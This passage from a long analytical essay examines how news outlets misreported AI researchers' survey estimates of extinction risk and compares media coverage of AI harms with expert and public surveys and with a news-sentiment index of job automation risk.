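The paper's abstract begins with forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and it gives the share of respondents who answered 10% or more but not the 5% median. AI Impacts' own short summary also begins with a forecast, reporting that researchers expected human-level AI one to five decades sooner than they had in the 2022 survey.

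VentureBeat made a similar choice. Its headline was about a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks within 20 years. Researchers gave roughly that answer to one question (2047), but others were asked a similar question about when machines could do all *occupations*, and their combined forecast was 2116. The data equally supported a headline putting human-level AI more than 90 years away.

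Most outlets seem to have emphasized the survey's result on extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in early January were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The reports varied more in their details, and several got them wrong.

Some articles reported a correct number but misdescribed it. IT Brew (2024) called 5% the "average estimate", which most readers would take to be the mean, but the means were between 9% and 19%. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported a 5% chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the question about losing control had a median of 10%. Gizmodo also wrote that about half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, when those researchers had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

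The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome. The 48% comes from the paper's abstract, where it is a share of only those respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance, so the mistake made researchers look less worried than they were.

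A more common mistake was to leave out "at least". BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributed a 5% estimate to "over 1,500" researchers, about 58% of those who answered. OODA Loop quotes a New Scientist report with the same mistake, that almost 58% considered that there was a 5% chance. Many of these researchers had given 10%, 20% or more, so the omission makes a wide range of opinion look like agreement on one number. TIME's *Katja Grace* correctly reported that a majority saw at least a 5% chance.

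Advocates have made mistakes too. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns of extinction from AI, cites the 48% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in the 2022 survey. It says the survey covered 738 conference attendees, but they were authors of conference papers, and only 559 answered this question. The page also quotes a 2024 remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, so the 2023 figure of 38% was probably available when its authors chose the higher one.

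In one place, the paper itself makes a small error of this kind, giving 51% as the share of respondents who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. If that were true, the median for that question would have been above 10%. The abstract has the correct wording, "at least".

### A median reported as a share of researchers

The news site Decrypt made a more serious mistake. It reported that 5% of the researchers saw a high chance of human extinction, but the survey had found that the median researcher put the chance at 5%. Decrypt turned the probability into a percentage of researchers, then had to supply a new probability and used "high".

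The median estimate and the share of researchers who see a high chance can't be calculated from each other. If 100 researchers all say 5%, the median is 5% and nobody sees a high chance. If 95 researchers say 0% and five say 90%, the median is 0% and 5% of them see a high chance. Decrypt's readers would have pictured something like the second group, in which a few people are very worried and the rest are not worried at all.

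In the survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, 38% gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%. These answers matched neither account. If a "high chance" means 25% or more, Decrypt's figure was about half the true one. If it means 5% or more, which many people would consider high for the end of humanity, Decrypt's figure was less than a tenth of the true one.

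The error would matter to a politician deciding whether worry about extinction is a fringe view. But software that scores tone would hardly detect it. A word list would give almost the same score to "Researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" and "5% of researchers see a high chance of human extinction" because they use almost the same words.

### Objections to the survey

Several researchers criticized the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. In his view, almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

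The assumption does not seem to explain the 5%. Only the question about five outcomes included it, and that question had the lowest mean and the lowest share of people giving 10% or more. The direct questions about extinction did not require it, but they came near the end of the survey, after people had spent time thinking about superhuman machines, which could have affected their answers.

Others left the survey as Dietterich did, and 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it answered no questions. AI Impacts replies that respondents could see only three pages before they had to answer a question, and that only the third page mentioned extinction, which means that many people probably left for other reasons. If all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, including them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%. That is a worst case, but it shows how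 easily missing answers can move a median when so many answers are close to it.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it did not specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or what the AI would be capable of. He also thought that vague talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems.

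This objection is harder to answer, because two researchers who both write 5% may be thinking of an engineered virus in 2040 and a slow loss of human influence over three centuries, and the results would not distinguish them. AI Impacts used several wordings to check that the answers were stable, but all of them are vague in the same way. LEAP's questions avoid much of this problem by specifying death tolls and dates. On distraction, it was mostly journalists who chose extinction for the headline. The survey also asked about nearer risks, and more respondents were seriously concerned about false information than about anything else on the list.

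Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as others. But their answers were similar, with 59% of them giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The survey has no similar comparison for the ethics researchers it missed.

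Other critics questioned the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it, and Scientific American noted that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism. AI Impacts replies that it has found such work easy to fund, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The second argument is stronger. The researchers have also published their questions and anonymised data, so critics who suspect the analysis is slanted can redo it. Funding could still have influenced which questions the researchers thought worth asking.

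Dietterich also doubted that many respondents had carefully analyzed the risk. Grace and colleagues largely agree. They write that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth, and report that rewording a timing question doubled the expected wait for human-level AI from 17 to 34 years. Grace's narrower defense of the survey is that it disproves the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, whether or not the 5% is a good forecast.

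This narrower defence is enough for comparing news with beliefs, because a survey can be a good measure of what researchers think even if it is a poor forecast of AI's effects. But the survey can't justify a headline that presents 5% as the risk itself.

### Other experts, other odds

The figure also depends on whom AI Impacts counts as an expert, and even similar groups can give different results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of 524 authors from two of the same conferences. Its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey.

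The differences are much larger between groups interested in AI for different reasons. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey about the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%.

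*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports even higher odds from the audience at a Harvard University event, who were not chosen for expertise. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range.

| Group | Survey | Outcome caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
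| Specialists in existential risk in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| Authors at AI venues | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Published 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | 40–60% |

The table somewhat exaggerates the disagreement because the outcomes and dates differ. Extinction alone is less likely than extinction or disempowerment, and AI advanced a great deal between 2022 and 2026. But the safety leaders' median was five times the authors' median, even though the safety leaders were considering a shorter period, and two or three years of progress seem unlikely to explain all of that difference. Selection may explain some of it, since people who think AI will probably be harmless rarely choose careers in AI safety.

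One advantage of the published researchers' 5% is that anyone can check who was on the list, and people got on it by publishing research rather than by holding a particular view. The safety leaders' 25% comes from people who have thought about the question much longer. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment (9%) than those who had thought about them little (5%).

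Grace and colleagues point out two possible explanations for such a gap. Thinking about a risk may improve people's estimates of it, in which case journalists should give more weight to safety specialists. Or people who are already worried may think about the risk more, in which case the 25% mainly reflects who goes to such meetings. Surveys that question different people each time can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to follow the same people from before they took an interest in AI risk and see whether their estimates rose as they learned more.

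## Which AI risks the news covers and which ones people name

AI Impacts asked researchers in its surveys for a probability of extinction, but their answers do not show whether extinction worries them more than deepfakes or lost jobs. Finding that out requires asking them to weigh AI's risks against each other. Their ranking can then be compared with a ranking of the same risks by the number of news articles that mention each one. Agenda-setting theory predicts that the two rankings will match, with people most often naming the risks that get the most coverage.

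### From 921,057 links to 12,385 articles

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, counted the AI risks in English-language news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched GDELT, a worldwide database of online news, for articles published between January 2022 and October 2024.

Thirty-one of the 40 search terms came from phrases that were common in New York Times articles about AI. The other nine came from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on AI failures. The list includes neutral terms such as "machine learning", but also "deepfake", "facial recognition" and "predictive policing", which often come up because something has gone wrong. The search may therefore have favoured stories about misuse and discrimination.

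The search returned 921,057 links. The researchers kept only links to outlets on an established list of news sources, which removed sites that copy other outlets' stories or distribute companies' press releases. This left 178,172 links, but they could download only 31,252 of the articles because the other pages had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up form.

The remaining articles are therefore mostly ones that anyone can read for free. The final corpus has 366 articles from the New York Times, about as many as from the website Mashable (347) and fewer than half as many as from Forbes (836). It may be a reasonable sample of what people without subscriptions see, but it is probably a worse sample of what officials and academics read. Nobody knows whether including the missing articles would have changed the order of the risks.

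Of the downloaded articles, 20,935 described some effect of AI, good or bad, and 12,385 (about 40% of all those downloaded) reported at least one harm. Xian and colleagues' software labelled a far smaller share of its articles negative, but a reporter can describe a harm such as a wrongful arrest or a data leak in neutral language.

### How a language model sorted the harms

Allaham and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI. The model then summarised each harm in a sentence, producing 36,793 summaries, or about three per article. Finally, it sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merged 56 existing classifications of AI risks.

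The researchers checked each step against their own reading. In a sample of 50 articles, they were satisfied with the summaries for 48. For the other two steps they labelled 300 examples by hand and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, the two measures that Fast and Horvitz used:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.82 at finding articles that described an effect and an average of 0.90 at sorting harms into categories. It seems to have missed some of these articles, since the researchers found an effect in 77% of their sample and the model found one in only 67% of the whole corpus. Its sorting was weakest for harms from how people interact with AI (0.76) and perfect for safety failures. But if the 300 harms resembled the rest, only about 20 to 40 of them were safety failures, so the true score for that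 category may well be lower.

| Category | Examples | US articles | UK articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Lost jobs, inequality, weak regulation, energy use | 37.4% | 36.8% |
| Malicious use | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks, fraud | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair decisions, hateful content | 20.2% | 21.2% |
| Safety failures and limitations | Unreliable systems, dangerous capabilities | 20.1% | 18.9% |
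| Misinformation | False information that AI produces by accident | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked personal data, hacked AI systems | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of autonomy | 9.2% | 10.9% |

The percentages are shares of the articles that reported a harm, and they add up to more than 100% because many articles reported several.

The order depends partly on how the repository groups the risks. The socioeconomic category has six subcategories, including concentration of power and competition between AI developers, while misinformation has two. If the researchers had counted jobs, regulation and energy use separately, malicious use might have come first in the United States, as it did in Britain.

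Differences between countries may also reflect differences between a few newsrooms. South African coverage had the largest share of socioeconomic harm (44.7%), but that is only 92 articles, and one website, the Daily Maverick, supplied 72% of the country's total. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of Israel's articles and the Guardian 38% of Britain's. The researchers found statistically significant differences between countries in every category except privacy and security, but their test treats articles from the same newsroom as independent, which they are not.

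### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Allaham and colleagues also compared the American articles by the political leaning of the outlet, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets gave less attention than left-leaning ones to socioeconomic harm (25.7% vs. 36.7% of articles), but more to malicious use (43.1% vs. 36.2%) and to discrimination and toxicity (36.1% vs. 24.9%).

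The examples make the last figure less surprising. Right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's Gemini portraying America's founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots that favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets wrote about algorithms that rejected Black mortgage applicants, and about police arresting a pregnant woman after a false match by facial recognition software. All of these stories count as coverage of discrimination, but left-leaning and right-leaning outlets' readers would have learned to worry about different things.

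Coverage of safety failures was similarly divided. Left-leaning outlets focused on systems that work badly, such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to get around. Right-leaning outlets focused on AI that is too capable, including AI that could escape human control or wipe out humanity. The researchers give these as typical examples and do not count them, so the size of the difference is unknown.

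The right-leaning group is also small, with only about 460 articles, and three sites (Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller) supplied about three quarters of them. NewsBusters's purpose is to document what its staff see as liberal bias in the media, so it is not surprising that it also reported such bias in chatbots. The "right-centre" group had the largest share of socioeconomic harm of any group (40.2%), but more than 90% of its articles came from Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business, so that result probably reflects business reporting more than politics.

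The safety failure category covers everything from a confused chatbot to human extinction, so the study cannot show how much coverage extinction received. But the category's total suggests an upper limit. Across all six countries, 2,366 articles reported a safety failure, which is 19% of the articles that reported a harm and less than 8% of those the researchers downloaded. The limit is rough because the model may have classified a few extinction stories elsewhere, for example under weapons.

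### What AI researchers name first

A team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). More than 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries took part in June and July 2024, and over three quarters of them worked at universities. The response rate was 7.6%, about half that of the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

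The team sorted 3,718 answers into topics by hand, assigning up to three to each. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they tried automated methods first but found that hand coding captured more of the range of answers. Karanam, who was the main coder, acknowledges that the topics reflect subjective judgment.

Malicious use was the most common topic, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). The public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%), general effects on society (5.2%), hype (5.1%) and bias (4.5%) came next. Existential risk, which the team defined as fear of catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people.

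Existential risk ranked 16th, but sampling error alone could change the order of the topics from ninth to 16th place, which all had between 3.4% and 4.0%. The team also counted three related worries separately, namely alignment and control of AI (4.0%), the development of advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). If no answer fell under more than one of these headings, these three and existential risk would together make up 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Karanam notes that more people worried about control than about extinction.

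Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use or the related topics of misuse, overuse and uncritical use. However one groups the topics, more researchers were worried about what people will do with AI than about what AI might do by itself.

Researchers' answers varied with their expectations of AI, their gender and where they worked. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental tasks, is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5% vs. 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% vs. 10%). Women named bias twice as often as men (8% vs. 4%). Researchers at companies named hype and jobs somewhat more often than those at universities, and almost no researchers at companies named the environment.

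How the question was asked also changed the ranking of concerns. When the same survey gave the researchers a fixed list of possible harms, 77% picked misinformation, 65% the use of data without consent and 59% cybercrime (Tech Brew, 2025). Only 8.8% named misinformation when they answered in their own words, and it ranked behind malicious use and misuse. A list reminds people of concerns they share but would not have thought of first, and it prevents them from naming anything not on it.

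O'Donovan and colleagues contrast the 3% with the prominence of existential risk in the media and policy, but they did not measure coverage. The six-country study does not settle the question either, because its upper limit of 19% is consistent with extinction getting several times more attention in the news than in the researchers' answers, or with it getting less. Extinction stories may also have been few but prominent, which an article count would not show.

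### A top worry and a probability

The UCL result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, because a person can name only one top worry. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance that fake videos will disrupt an election at 90%. They may well name the fake videos. If every researcher answered this way, the median probability of extinction would be 5% and nobody would name it as their top worry.

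A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1% could still name it first because nothing else would be as bad. The share of researchers who name a risk therefore doesn't measure how likely they think it is.

Anyone who really believed in a 5% chance of extinction should arguably worry about it most. If the researcher in the example ranked risks by probability times severity, extinction would come first as long as it was more than 18 times as bad as a disrupted election (0.90 / 0.05 = 18), and almost everyone would agree that it is. So either most researchers do not rank their worries this way, or they gave the 5% figure when asked and rarely think about it otherwise.

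Both are plausible, since people tend to worry about what is already happening and what they might be able to prevent. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise probability questions for hiding the uncertainty and diversity of researchers' views. But their own question hides differences too, because the 97% who named another worry could hold any opinion about extinction, from dismissing it to giving it a one-in-four chance.

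The two surveys' results agree fairly well where their questions were similar. More researchers in the AI Impacts survey were seriously concerned about false information than about any other nearer-term risk, and researchers in the UCL survey chose it most often from a list of risks.

The order changes again when experts are asked about severity. In the late-2025 Delphi study described by Noetel, dangerous AI capabilities were among the five risks that experts expected to cause the most severe harm within five years. Some of the difference from the UCL survey may be due to the choice of experts or to more than a year of AI progress. But the same expert could easily have named misinformation in the UCL survey and rated dangerous capabilities as more severe in the Delphi study.

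### Pew's seven concerns

In the 2024 surveys that compared American experts and the public, McClain and colleagues asked how concerned people were about seven specific problems. The table shows the shares who were extremely or very concerned. (They are sums of rounded figures, so some may be a point off.)

| Concern | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
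| AI being used to impersonate people | 65% | 78% |
| Misuse of personal information | 59% | 70% |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 52% | 58% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Job loss | 25% | 56% |

Experts and the public share the same top three concerns. They disagree most about jobs, with a gap of 31 points, and human connection, with a gap of 20. Experts' level of concern varied more from problem to problem, while more than half of the public was highly concerned about each one.

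A rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are. For each concern, take the difference d between its rank among experts and its rank among the public. With n concerns, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 18, so the result is 1 − 108/336, or 0.68. With only seven items, a result this high could be due to chance. Half of that sum comes from bias, which ranks fourth among experts and last among the public. But the public's last four concerns are within three points of each other, so the public could easily have ranked bias fourth too.

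*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) also reports that researchers and the public in Britain share concerns about disinformation, the use of data and cybercrime, although researchers are more positive about AI's benefits. Experts and the public therefore seem closer in how they rank AI's risks than in how they feel about AI overall.

### Where the rankings can be compared

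Only three risks have a reasonably close match in the news study, the UCL survey and Pew's surveys.

| Risk | Allaham and colleagues, US articles | O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers | McClain and colleagues, experts | McClain and colleagues, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias or discrimination | 20.2% | 4.5% | 55% | 55% |
| False information | 19.5% | 8.8% | 70% | 66% |
| Privacy | 14.4% | 4.0% | 59% | 70% |

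The percentages are shares of different things (articles, top worries and people who are highly concerned), so only the order within each column can be compared. False information comes first for both groups of specialists, while privacy comes first for the public. Bias is narrowly first in the news, although neither Pew sample put it above the other two. The order is the same in British and American coverage.

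Even these matches are approximate. One UCL researcher's answer about fake news and videos that influence voters counts as misinformation in that survey, but it would fall under malicious use in the news study because someone made the videos on purpose. If the news study had classed deliberate falsehoods as misinformation, false information would probably have ranked above bias there too.

The other risks do not match closely enough across the surveys and the news study to compare in a table. Job loss is a separate item in both surveys but only one part of the largest news category. Pew's list includes impersonation but no other malicious use, and it omits extinction and loss of control. Hype and poor public understanding, which together account for about a tenth of the UCL answers, have no category of their own in the news study.

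In June 2025 another survey by Pew Research Center (2025) asked American adults to describe AI's risks in their own words rather than choose from a fixed list. It found that 57% rated the risks to society as high. The most common reason in this group, given by 27% of them (about 15% of all adults), was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. New Space Economy (2025) lists the next reasons as inaccurate information (18%), loss of control over AI (17%), malicious use (11%) and job loss (9%).

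American news coverage ranks the nearest categories in exactly the opposite order from the poll. Human–computer interaction had the smallest share of articles, followed by misinformation, safety failures, malicious use and socioeconomic harm. The exact reversal is partly an accident of how the categories are defined, since job loss is only part of socioeconomic harm and loss of control is only part of safety failures. Misinformation and safety failures are also nearly tied in the news, as are inaccurate information and loss of control in the poll.

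The mismatch over human abilities is harder to dismiss, because the repository's human–computer interaction category covers overreliance, weaker social ties and the loss of mental abilities, which fits what people told Pew. GPT-4o was least accurate on this category, but it would have had to miss about three quarters of the cases for the category to actually be as common as socioeconomic harm.

This is evidence against using article counts to estimate which AI risks people will name, at least for the US. It is weaker evidence against agenda-setting theory, because the news corpus ends eight months before the poll, omits television and social media, and lacks most paywalled articles. People can also see some effects of AI for themselves. A parent whose child uses a chatbot to do homework can start worrying about it without reading the news, while reporters may find little to write about until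 there is a lawsuit or a new study.

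## News sentiment as a measure of AI's threat to jobs

Researchers have explicitly proposed news sentiment as a proxy for AI's threat to jobs. In *News Sentiment as a Dynamic Predictor of Job Automation Risk*, Bouquet, Sheffi and Kaboli use about two million articles to score tasks, jobs and sectors for automation risk. Most earlier measures rated each occupation once and may now be out of date, whereas researchers can recalculate a news score every week.

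The argument for using news sentiment to measure AI's threat to jobs is about company executives rather than experts or the public. If executives use the news to make forecasts, copy other companies, and fear missing out on new technology, the news should help show which tasks companies are about to automate.

### From two million articles to a score

The articles come from the New York Times and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), and cover 2017 to 2024. The software reads only the headline and a short summary of each article, plus the keywords for Times articles.

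The researchers first find articles about automation. A language model turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers compare each article with short sentences about how automation, machine learning and related technologies affect tasks or jobs. They keep the 10% of articles that match best.

They then match articles to about 2,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. For each task, they keep the 1% of articles closest in meaning to its description.

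A second model estimates the probability that each article is positive, neutral or negative. The article's sentiment score is

s = 1 − p(positive) − p(negative) = p(neutral).

The score for a task is a weighted average,

task exposure = Σ(s · u · v) / Σ(u · v),

where u is the article's similarity to the automation sentences and v is its similarity to the task. Each calculation uses the previous two years of news, so the score for 1 January 2022 comes from articles published in 2020 and 2021.

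A job's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by how often workers do them. A daily task counts seven times as much as one that workers do about once a week. A sector's score is the average for its jobs, weighted by the number of workers. Finally, the researchers rescale the results so that the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 1. These are some of the scores for December 2023:

| | High scores | Low scores |
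|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Legal (0.86), education and libraries (0.61) | Food preparation and serving (0.28), installation and repair (0.28) |
| Jobs | Judicial law clerks (0.90), title examiners (0.87) | Dishwashers (0.38), private household cooks (0.41) |
| Tasks | Weighing parcels (0.96), determining geographic coordinates (0.95) | Removing worn or damaged materials (0.07), capturing or killing animals (0.08) |

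The legal sector's score of 0.86 is its position on a scale from the lowest to the highest score in the data. It does not mean that lawyers have an 86% chance of losing their jobs, or that AI can do 86% of their work.

### Why neutral articles raise the score

Bouquet and colleagues chose this formula because they think strongly positive or negative articles are likely to be opinionated or politically motivated. It does not distinguish hope from alarm, so an enthusiastic article about a new AI tool and an angry one about the layoffs it caused both get low scores, while a dry report on either gets a high one.

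Suppose two equally relevant articles match a task. One is a dry report with s = 0.9 and the other is an angry account of job losses with s = 0.2, so the task scores their average, 0.55. If the newspaper had covered the job losses as drily as the first story, the task would score 0.9, even though the threat to workers would be the same.

The formula also fits poorly with the theory behind it. If executives adopt AI because they fear missing out, excited articles should influence them most, but the score discounts those articles.

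Relevance to automation has less influence than one might expect, because u and v only determine how much each article counts in the average. If every article matched to a task has s = 0.7, the task scores 0.7 before rescaling, whether the articles are entirely about automation or barely mention it. The number of articles may not matter either. (As printed, the formula sums the two-year window on top and all of the task's articles below, in which case a recent surge in coverage would raise the score. This may just be a slip in the notation.)

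Many of the articles probably have little to do with automation. A tenth of two million is 200,000, but Fast and Horvitz found only about 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots in more than 3 million Times articles up to 2016. AI coverage has grown a lot since then, but surely not to a tenth of everything the two outlets publish.

The ranking could therefore partly reflect how reporters write about different subjects. News about court procedure is usually dry, while stories about killing animals are often upsetting and stories about food are often cheerful. That alone might put law clerks near the top and cooks near the bottom. Recalculating the scores with articles unrelated to automation would be an easy check. If legal work still came first, the ranking would reflect the tone of legal reporting more than the threat from AI.

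### How the researchers validated it

Bouquet and colleagues compared their job scores with earlier measures of automation. The scores had a correlation of 0.67 with an index of AI exposure that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, so the two share about 45% of their variation. The correlation was only 0.12 with Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock's measure of how suitable jobs are for machine learning, and about −0.5 with two measures of exposure to robots.

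They also compared the news score with lists of occupations from two other studies. Of 34 occupations with no tasks exposed to language models, 27 had news scores in the bottom quarter, compared with the eight or nine expected by chance. The score matched Kochhar's 2023 classification for 15 of 19 highly exposed occupations but only 7 of 19 with low exposure.

These results are better than chance, but a much cruder index might do nearly as well. An index that scores every desk job 1 and every manual job 0 should correlate positively with most measures of AI exposure and negatively with measures of robot exposure. A harder test would be whether the news score can distinguish between desk jobs, such as accountants and human resources managers.

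The choice of news outlet matters too. The correlation with the Felten index was still 0.67 with Times articles alone, but it fell to 0.38 with AFP articles alone. The share of variation in common falls from 45% to 14%, so AFP alone is a much weaker proxy, although Bouquet and colleagues describe the two outlets' performance as similar. They suggest that AFP does worse because it is less focused on the United States.

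All of these comparisons test agreement on which jobs are more exposed than others, but the main advantage of a news score is supposed to be that it follows change. Bouquet and colleagues did not check whether a rise in a job's score came before a rise in AI use or a fall in employment. They also did not compare the score with forecasts or polls.

### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent.

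The main employment question was about the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. Respondents forecast it given everything they expected to happen, and again on the assumption of rapid AI progress by 2030, in a scenario much like LEAP's. The medians were:

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
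|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation in 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Participation in 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2045–2049, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance on average. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for unemployment in 2050 was 6%, compared with 8% among AI experts. Many people would presumably stop looking for work, and the unemployment rate does not count them.

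Some of the fall in participation would happen without much help from AI, because the population is ageing. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with one in which progress is slow and participation falls to 59.2% by 2050. The difference is 4.2 percentage points. In an adult population of about 270 million, that is

0.042 × 270 million ≈ 11 million people,

which they rounded to 10 million.

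The trade press reported the survey in different tones. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* based its headline on the rapid scenario, while InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* used the overall forecasts. Both headlines are defensible, but a tone index would probably score the first as negative and the second as neutral or mildly positive, even though both reflect the same economists' beliefs.

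Economists also disagreed a lot, which the median forecasts don't show. Karger and colleagues found that the disagreement was mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it would arrive. This is a problem for a news proxy because articles about new AI systems may help readers judge how fast AI is improving, but give them much less information about how quickly companies will adopt it or whether new jobs will replace old ones.

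Economists' forecasts for types of work also differ from the news score, which ranks manual work lowest and legal work highest. Economists expected blue-collar jobs to shrink from about 13% of the labour force to 11% by 2050, or to 8% if AI progress is rapid. They expected the white-collar share to rise slightly, or to stay about the same with rapid progress. The forecasts and the news score are compatible if robots, trade or retirement reduce manual employment while AI changes office jobs without eliminating them. But the news score would often be a wrong guide to where economists expect jobs to disappear.

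Karger and colleagues made a similar comparison with a well-known exposure index by Eloundou and colleagues. They found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and the share of economists who expected its employment to grow by 2030. The economists' answers were rough, since each person ranked only ten of 43 broad groups. Still, the news score has been validated only by its agreement with exposure indices, and such agreement seems to be poor evidence that a measure matches expert forecasts of employment.

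### What the public expects

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In 2024, 64% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts in a parallel survey. By June 2026, the share of adults expecting fewer jobs had risen to 71%, according to Pew, and only 5% expected more. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

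General concern about AI hardly changed over the same two years, so a news index that matched it would not have shown the growing pessimism about jobs.

The public is more pessimistic than experts about whether AI will reduce the number of jobs, but not about the size of the loss. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public's median forecasts for labor force participation were at least as high as the economists'. One explanation is that Pew asks only whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs, so people who expect a tiny loss give the same answer as people who expect mass unemployment. The samples also differ, since Karger and colleagues used an online panel whose members were willing to complete a very long survey. The participation rate can also fall without a fall in the number of jobs if the population grows.

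The public also wanted more protection than economists did:

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 72% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62% | 64% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 48% |
| Guaranteed federal job | 14% | 57% |

The public's support for a job guarantee can't come from forecasting larger job losses than economists do. Many people may like the idea whatever happens with AI, or want insurance against an outcome they think is unlikely.

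### What the news score tracks

The news score could reflect actual exposure to AI, experts' forecasts, public worry or companies' announcements. The evidence is strongest for exposure, but the score may do little more than separate desk jobs from manual ones. It matches expert forecasts poorly, at least for blue-collar jobs.

The scores are unlikely to measure public worry, because the formula gives low scores to the emotional articles in which worry would show. We can't use polls to check this, because the published scores end in 2024, the year of the first of Pew's two polls on this question, which leaves no period over which to compare changes.

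Company announcements are more plausible. News agencies often report them in the neutral language that the formula rewards, and most outsiders learn from them that a bank or a retailer has automated something. But companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, since a firm that blames AI may sound more modern than one that blames weak sales. A score based on such reports would repeat the exaggeration.

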